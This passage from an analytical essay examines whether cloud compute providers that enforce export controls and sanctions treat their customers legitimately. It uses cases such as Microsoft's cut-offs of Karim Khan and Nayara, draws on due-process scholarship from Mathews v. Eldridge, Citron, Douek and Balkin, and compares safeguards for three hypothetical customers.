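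In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's investigation of Israel. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and that it never stopped or suspended services to the court itself. Its statement did not make clear who had disconnected him.

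Khan was the sanctions' intended target, not a false positive, so an appeal to Microsoft could have achieved little. An American court would probably also have protected Microsoft from a lawsuit, because the order rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. His dispute was with the US government, but as a Briton working abroad he would have found it harder to challenge the order than two American human rights advocates who had worked with his office. In July 2025 they persuaded a federal judge, on free speech grounds, to block its use against them. The International Criminal Court itself reportedly decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

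Nayara Energy, which is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, runs one of India's largest oil refineries. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later, its employees lost access to their Microsoft email and other services. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had fully paid for its licences, that Microsoft had acted without warning on its own reading of EU law, and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft said only that it was talking to the EU about keeping the service going. It restored access by 30 July, and Nayara withdrew the case before the court ruled on the dispute.

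Microsoft may have had a good legal reason to be careful, since EU sanctions bind its European subsidiaries. But if it could lawfully restore the service eight days later under the same sanctions, it could perhaps have asked the EU before switching it off. Nayara also had advantages that the X-ray company lacks, including a large legal budget and a country that depends on its fuel.

Two weeks before the story about Khan appeared, Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe, it would contest the order by every legal means available, including in court. It offered to write this into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. A provider is often better placed than its customers to challenge such an order, because it receives the order and can afford lawyers. But the promise would not help a customer whom Microsoft dropped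 under its own terms, or one on a sanctions list that Microsoft considered lawful.

### The price of each mistake

A company can be penalised for serving a restricted customer even if it did not know it was breaking the rules. In 2017 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to two organisations on the Entity List. FedEx settled for $500,000 and agreed to outside audits covering four years. It had already paid $370,000 over six earlier charges. FedEx then sued, arguing that a carrier should not be liable for helping with a violation it knew nothing about. Judge Millett (2022) upheld the government's position in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*. According to Steptoe's *Shipping carrier sent packing as court rejects challenge*, the lower court had thought the strict standard fair because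 carriers are "repeat players" with the knowledge and scale to cope. BIS could make the same argument about a large cloud provider.

In the 2017 accusation, as Millett recounts, BIS also alleged that FedEx knew or should have known that its screening software didn't flag a recipient unless the name matched the Entity List exactly, even if the address was the same or nearly the same. Requiring an exact match would have spared the X-ray company. A provider that reads about the case will learn to match names more loosely, and BIS doesn't appear to have ever penalised a company for matching them too loosely.

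The amounts at stake for the neocloud are just as lopsided. Suppose BIS treated the transfer of 500 chips worth $30,000 each to a banned use as one transaction. The chips would be worth $15 million, and the maximum civil penalty of twice that would be $30 million. Most settlements are far lower, but it is the figure a nervous compliance officer would see. If the neocloud wrongly dropped the X-ray company, the contract would limit its liability to $300,000, and it might owe nothing. Suppose it expected to owe nothing and to lose only $20,000 in profit. Using the earlier formula, the neocloud would save money by cutting the customer off whenever the chance of a violation was above:

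20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 30,000,000) ≈ 0.07%

If the neocloud also expected to pay the full $300,000, the threshold would rise to about 1%. It would therefore tolerate about 15 times more doubt about a customer that could reliably collect even a capped sum.

A regulator ordered Bank of America and Wells Fargo to compensate people whose accounts they had wrongly frozen, so bank customers don't have to rely on their own lawsuits. The US Federal Trade Commission has general powers over unfair business practices, and in February 2025 it asked the public for examples of technology platforms denying users access. But it does not appear to have penalised any cloud provider for a wrongful suspension.

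## What makes private enforcement of public rules legitimate

The X-ray company would probably recover little from the neocloud and nothing from the government, even if everyone involved had obeyed the law. That doesn't settle whether the cut-off was legitimate, which depends on whether the company has good reason to accept the neocloud's power even when the neocloud makes a mistake.

Legitimacy differs from legality and effectiveness. For example, two neoclouds might use the same software, catch the same violators, and each wrongly cut off five customers a year, as their contracts allow. The first tells each of those customers which name it matched and restores the account within two days if the customer sends the right papers. The second never replies. They are equally legal and effective, but only the first gives its innocent customers a reason to put up with its mistakes.

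Effectiveness still matters, because nobody has a reason to suffer for a rule that achieves nothing. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A Malaysian start-up mistakenly cut off from its chips could fairly ask what its loss had achieved while that route stayed open.

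Enforcement can also be popular without being legitimate. Tom Tyler's 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, based on interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago, found that people were more willing to accept the authority of police and courts if they thought the procedures were fair, even when the outcome went against them. But an appeals team might earn the same undeserved goodwill by being polite while never reversing a decision.

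### The argument in four steps

The case for safeguards runs as follows:

1. Losing compute can end a company or a research project.
2. A provider that enforces a public rule is exercising public power.
3. Anyone who exercises public power over others owes them reasons, a review and a remedy.
4. Enforcement through compute providers is therefore illegitimate without these safeguards.

Many customers can rent chips from someone else, as a provider could say in reply to the first step, and a studio rendering a film might move in a day. But the proposals for compute enforcement partly depend on switching being hard. Heim and colleagues considered a developer who tries to avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a training run among providers. They estimated that the developer would need more than ten providers, and thought it would be very hard to find that many with enough capacity. They also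 want providers to exchange information to catch such customers, so an innocent customer flagged by mistake at one provider could then be flagged at others.

Their estimate concerns the largest training runs. A customer that needs 500 chips has more choice, though how much more depends on where it is. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-east Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, which might help a local start-up that can afford to buy them. So the first step holds only for some customers, and a provider usually can't tell whether it holds for the one it is cutting off.

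The usual objection to the second step, that businesses may choose their customers, does not fit this case because the neocloud acted on a government policy. A neocloud can drop someone who pays late without a hearing, and Heim and colleagues describe providers as making their own choices about prices and customers. But the neocloud had no commercial reason to drop the X-ray company, which was paying it $30,000 a day. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule, gives the purpose as preventing companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. The government chose the target and set the penalties, and the neocloud only decided whom they applied to.

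This claim about fairness doesn't give the customer a constitutional case, because American courts use a narrower test for when a private decision counts as the government's. The claim is also weaker when the provider wrote the rule. If one provider banned the training of models that can design viruses, customers who disliked the wording could go elsewhere, but if every large provider adopted the same ban, they would face something very like a law that no legislature had passed.

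Some providers also compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents out chips and builds its own AI models. Heim and colleagues worry that a provider with close ties to a developer might help it hide violations. A provider could also interpret a rule strictly against a rival, which is another reason not to leave the final decision to the provider.

A provider owes its customers reasons, a review and a remedy when it cuts them off, even if its software is accurate. A low error rate does little for a company that has been cut off by mistake. The company needs reasons so that it can point out the mistake, and a review so that someone has to consider its objection. Without a remedy, it would bear all the harm from a mistake made in enforcing a rule meant to protect everyone.

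Officials could object that explanations warn violators and that reviews give them time. Violators do exist, and Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its share of the server and cooling. The objection is a good reason to delay some safeguards and replace others, but not to remove them all. A provider can freeze an account first and explain afterwards, and if the reasons have to stay secret, an independent reviewer can still see them.

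The threshold determines which firms are affected. If it is high enough, defenders of compute enforcement can object that it affects only a few large firms, which can look after themselves.

### Whether only a few large firms are affected

Egan and Heim meant their threshold to spare all but the largest developers, and they thought a Chinese customer's use of a few advanced chips would not in itself be a strategic concern. Heim and colleagues likewise expected to affect only customers whose computing jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

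The November rule's threshold of about 760 H100s is much lower. At $2.50 an hour, a chip costs $60 a day:

a training run of 10^26 operations: 5.4 million chip-days × $60 = $324 million

760 H100s for 30 days: 760 × 30 × $60 ≈ $1.4 million

Even the second figure can be the combined spending of many customers, because the rule counts a data centre's customers from the listed countries together. Ninety-five customers, each using one eight-chip server and spending $480 a day, would reach the threshold. A large data centre that wants to stay below it therefore has to know the ultimate parent of even its eight-chip customers.

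The claim that few customers are affected was reasonable for the schemes that Egan, Heim and their colleagues proposed, but it doesn't fit the rule now in force, at least outside the United States. Even so, few customers may be cut off, since most will pass the checks and never notice them. Nobody has published how many customers have lost access.

Even if the rules affect few customers, that is a poor argument against safeguards, because a few appeals are cheap to hear. Appeals become a serious expense only when the rules reach thousands of small customers, and then it is no longer true that few are affected. Heim and colleagues also warn that compliance costs could keep smaller firms out of the market and concentrate power in the largest cloud companies.

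### The Mathews v. Eldridge test

American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone before taking something away by applying a standard test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. George Eldridge received disability benefits. After reviewing a health questionnaire he had completed and his doctors' reports, officials wrote to him that his disability had ended, gave their reasons and invited him to reply. He did, but they stopped the payments anyway. He argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Court disagreed, because he could have a hearing afterwards and would receive all the missing payments if he won.

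The due process test from Mathews v. Eldridge weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. The test binds only the government, so it can help assess whether a neocloud treats its customers fairly, but it gives those customers no rights against the company.

One factor is how much the customer loses. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it treated disability benefits as less urgent, though Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the Eldridge family had lost its home and furniture. A company's access to chips would probably rank lower still. But a provider can't restore a lost training slot the way an agency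 can repay missed benefits, so this factor weighs more heavily for a customer in the middle of a training run than for one that could start next month.

The Court was reassured about the risk of a mistake because disability decisions rested mostly on routine medical reports, which a person could answer in writing. It was less persuaded by statistics. For the same programme, one side cited a reversal rate of 58.6%, counting only appealed decisions, and the other cited 3.3%, counting all decisions.

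Documents can usually settle an ownership check, as they can a disability decision. The neocloud would learn more from the fund's registration papers than from an oral hearing, so a written exchange would remove most of the risk of error. A workload flag is different, because the customer has to explain what its program does and the provider will have further questions. A call between the two firms' engineers would be more useful there than an exchange of forms. Eldridge lost his case, but before his payments stopped he had received reasons, access to his file and a chance to answer, none of which the X-ray company got.

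**The public's interest.** The government wants to stop violators quickly. For training runs, it is possible to estimate what two days' notice would cost:

500 chips: 1,000 chip-days, or 0.02% of a run of 10^26 operations

60,000 chips: 120,000 chip-days, or about 2%

A violator therefore gains little training from the delay, even if it is one of the largest customers. It might use the two days to download its model, but the provider could block large downloads during that time. Giving notice would be far more dangerous during an attack on a hospital's computers, and courts accept that some emergencies justify acting before a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize, without a prior hearing, poultry that inspectors considered rotten, since the owner could sue afterwards.

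Together, the three factors favour giving a customer notice and a chance to reply in writing before cutting it off over its ownership. For a suspicious workload, they favour a partial restriction, with a review within days. A provider that detects an attack in progress could freeze the account at once and review the decision afterwards.

The test has a weakness that matters for small customers. Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar, objected in 1976 that it treats procedure as a way of reducing costs and leaves out the value to people of being heard. If a neocloud has to pay a lawyer $5,000 to review the account of a customer that spends $480 a day, the test may not require any review, and the customer would have to accept a mistake because correcting it was too expensive. The test would still support telling the customer which two names the software matched, because that costs almost nothing.

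### Citron, Douek and Balkin

Three other legal scholars disagree about what the main danger is. They wrote about welfare offices and online speech, so their work applies to compute only by analogy.

Danielle Citron's 2008 article *Technological Due Process* is about government software that decides cases. Her main example is Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules. One imposed income limits that had no basis in law and denied health coverage to women with breast cancer. Nobody had voted for these limits or consulted the public about them. Citron concluded that programmers who turn a policy into code can change it without anyone noticing, and that officials then trust the computer too readily.

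She proposed that agencies test their software, let outsiders examine the code, and record the facts and rules behind every decision. Officials who relied on a computer's answer would have to explain why. She also suggested correcting the *Mathews* test to account for everyone harmed by the same software fault, which could be thousands of people. Paying an expert to examine the software looks extravagant if the test considers only the benefit to one person.

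The X-ray company's trouble began this way, when someone at the screening firm or the neocloud chose how similar two names had to be before the software flagged them. The November rule doesn't set that threshold, yet the threshold determined what happened to the company. Publishing it would help customers but also show violators how much to change a name, so it might be better to disclose it to an independent tester than to the public.

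In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Evelyn Douek argued that appeals about single posts can't hold a social media company to account when it makes millions of decisions a day. Few users appeal, those who do aren't typical, and restoring one post leaves the faulty system in place. She would regulate the system itself by requiring companies to separate the staff who enforce rules from those responsible for growth and lobbying, keep records of contacts with governments, publish annual plans, and have their work audited. Users with the same complaint could bring it jointly.

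Evidence from other fields supports part of Douek's argument. SSLMate won back its account but was suspended again, and few banned Anthropic users appeal. But the argument depends on scale, and a neocloud with 300 large customers can examine every case properly. An audit that later improves the software also won't save a training run that has already been stopped.

Jack Balkin is more concerned with the government's role. His 2018 essay, *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, describes how states now control speech by pressuring the companies that carry it. A company that faces a penalty for carrying someone else's unlawful speech will remove lawful speech too, because it gains little by defending the speaker. Balkin called this collateral censorship. No court has to decide that the speech was unlawful before the company removes it.

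Providers that drop lawful customers for fear of export penalties are responding to the same incentive. Balkin would have social media companies give their users due process, but would treat some basic infrastructure more like a common carrier, such as a railway, which must serve everyone on equal terms. Chip rental seems closer to the railway, but a common carrier's duty to serve would conflict with a duty to refuse certain customers. A government could avoid this conflict by naming the customers to refuse, as the US does with its Entity List, and requiring providers to serve everyone else. It would then have to investigate customers itself, and it might miss a violator that a provider would have spotted.

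### Customers who had no vote

American companies can help elect the people responsible for the November rule, but companies in Malaysia, which the rule treats less favourably, can't. Stan reported that exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Two data centres on the same street in Johor could therefore face different rules if only one has an American parent. If Washington decides that a country tolerates evasion, it could impose penalties such as adding organisations to the Entity List.

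Most countries have little leverage over rules of this kind. Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins mapped the public cloud's AI chips in a 2024 paper, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, and found that some countries host chips suited to training advanced models, others host chips better suited to running finished ones, and many host none. The New York Times reported in June 2025, using figures from Oxford researchers, that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the centres that other organisations used for AI work. A start-up in a country without such data centres has to rent from abroad, under rules that its own government neither wrote nor enforces.

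Hosting the chips helps only so much, as Malaysia's advice to its data centres to drop Megaspeed suggests.

Foreigners have some influence over the rules. They can comment on the November rule until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies raise concerns through trade associations. The same firm notes that American allies had protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before the Trump administration abandoned it. That rule also gave governments room to negotiate. According to Perkins Coie, a country could double its quota of high-end chips from about 50,000 to about 100,000 by giving the United States certain assurances. But these channels mostly serve governments and large firms, and a ten-person start-up is unlikely to have the support of either.

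An American official could fairly defend refusing to sell on the grounds that no country lets foreigners vote on its export rules and nobody has a right to American chips. That defence is less convincing when a provider mistakenly cuts off a lawful customer it already has a contract with. Americans also have little electoral control here, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and it took effect before anyone could comment. But an American company can lobby its representative in Congress and may have constitutional rights to notice. A foreign company may have neither, so it depends more on the provider to explain its decisions, review them and remedy mistakes.

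Egan and Heim considered it an advantage that their scheme would help the United States enforce AI standards internationally. This is a problem for foreign customers, who cannot vote in the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest two arrangements that could reduce it. A provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with Washington. The customer would then be dealing with officials it could help to vote out. Countries could also set common standards through a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering.

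That model has its own gap in representation, because the task force has about 40 members while more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Myanmar isn't a member, but its customers would count as high-risk under Egan and Heim's scheme because of the task force's list.

### Three customers and four views

The four approaches lead to different advice for different customers. In the first hypothetical case, a frontier lab, one that builds the most advanced models, is training on 60,000 chips. Its provider says the lab has used more compute than its government approval allows, but the lab thinks the provider counted a failed run twice. The other two customers are from earlier cases. One is the university whose climate simulation looks like AI training, and the other is the Singapore start-up that rents 50 chips from a neocloud that wrongly treats it as having a Chinese parent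 company.

None of the scholars has ruled on such cases, but their arguments suggest these priorities:

| | Frontier lab | University group | Foreign start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citron | A record of how the software counted the chip-hours | Tests of the classifier on scientific programs before the provider uses it | The facts and the ownership rule that the software applied |
| Douek | A decision by staff with no stake in the provider's own AI models | A joint complaint from all research groups with the same false flag | An audit of how often the provider drops customers with foreign owners |
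| Balkin | An order from the regulator to the lab itself | Continued service until a public authority finds a violation | Lower penalties for providers that check carefully and still miss a violator |
| *Mathews* | A meeting between engineers before any cut-off | Fewer chips at first, then a review within days | Two days' notice and a chance to reply in writing |

Under Balkin's approach, the regulator would bypass the provider in the frontier lab's case. It already knows the lab, because it approved the training run, so it can demand the records and decide the case itself. Under the *Mathews* test, the provider could make the decision as long as the lab could challenge the count first. Douek's separation of staff matters most if the provider sells a competing model.

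The university would do better under *Mathews* than under Douek's approach if it needs its results this month. A joint complaint could stop the classifier from flagging climate models in future, but it might take a year. Citron's tests could have prevented the flag if someone had thought to include a climate model.

The start-up's position depends on when the neocloud makes its mistake. If the start-up already rents the 50 chips, a notice and a copy of its shareholder register should be enough to correct the mistake. If the neocloud turned it away at sign-up, the start-up may not even know why, and it hasn't lost anything it already had, which is the kind of loss the *Mathews* test starts from. Douek's audit could still reveal that the neocloud refuses nearly every applicant with a Chinese shareholder. Balkin's lower penalties would give the neocloud less reason to refuse them, but would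 also make it less careful about real violators.

A neocloud that can afford only one more employee could hire an auditor, as Douek would recommend, or someone to answer appeals, which *Mathews* tends to support. If it has 300 large customers, hiring someone to answer appeals is better, because three or four wrongful flags a year give an auditor little to find and each could end a customer's project. If it has 100,000 customers who sign up by credit card, one person could not answer all the appeals, and an auditor might help more customers by finding a single bad setting in the name-matching software.
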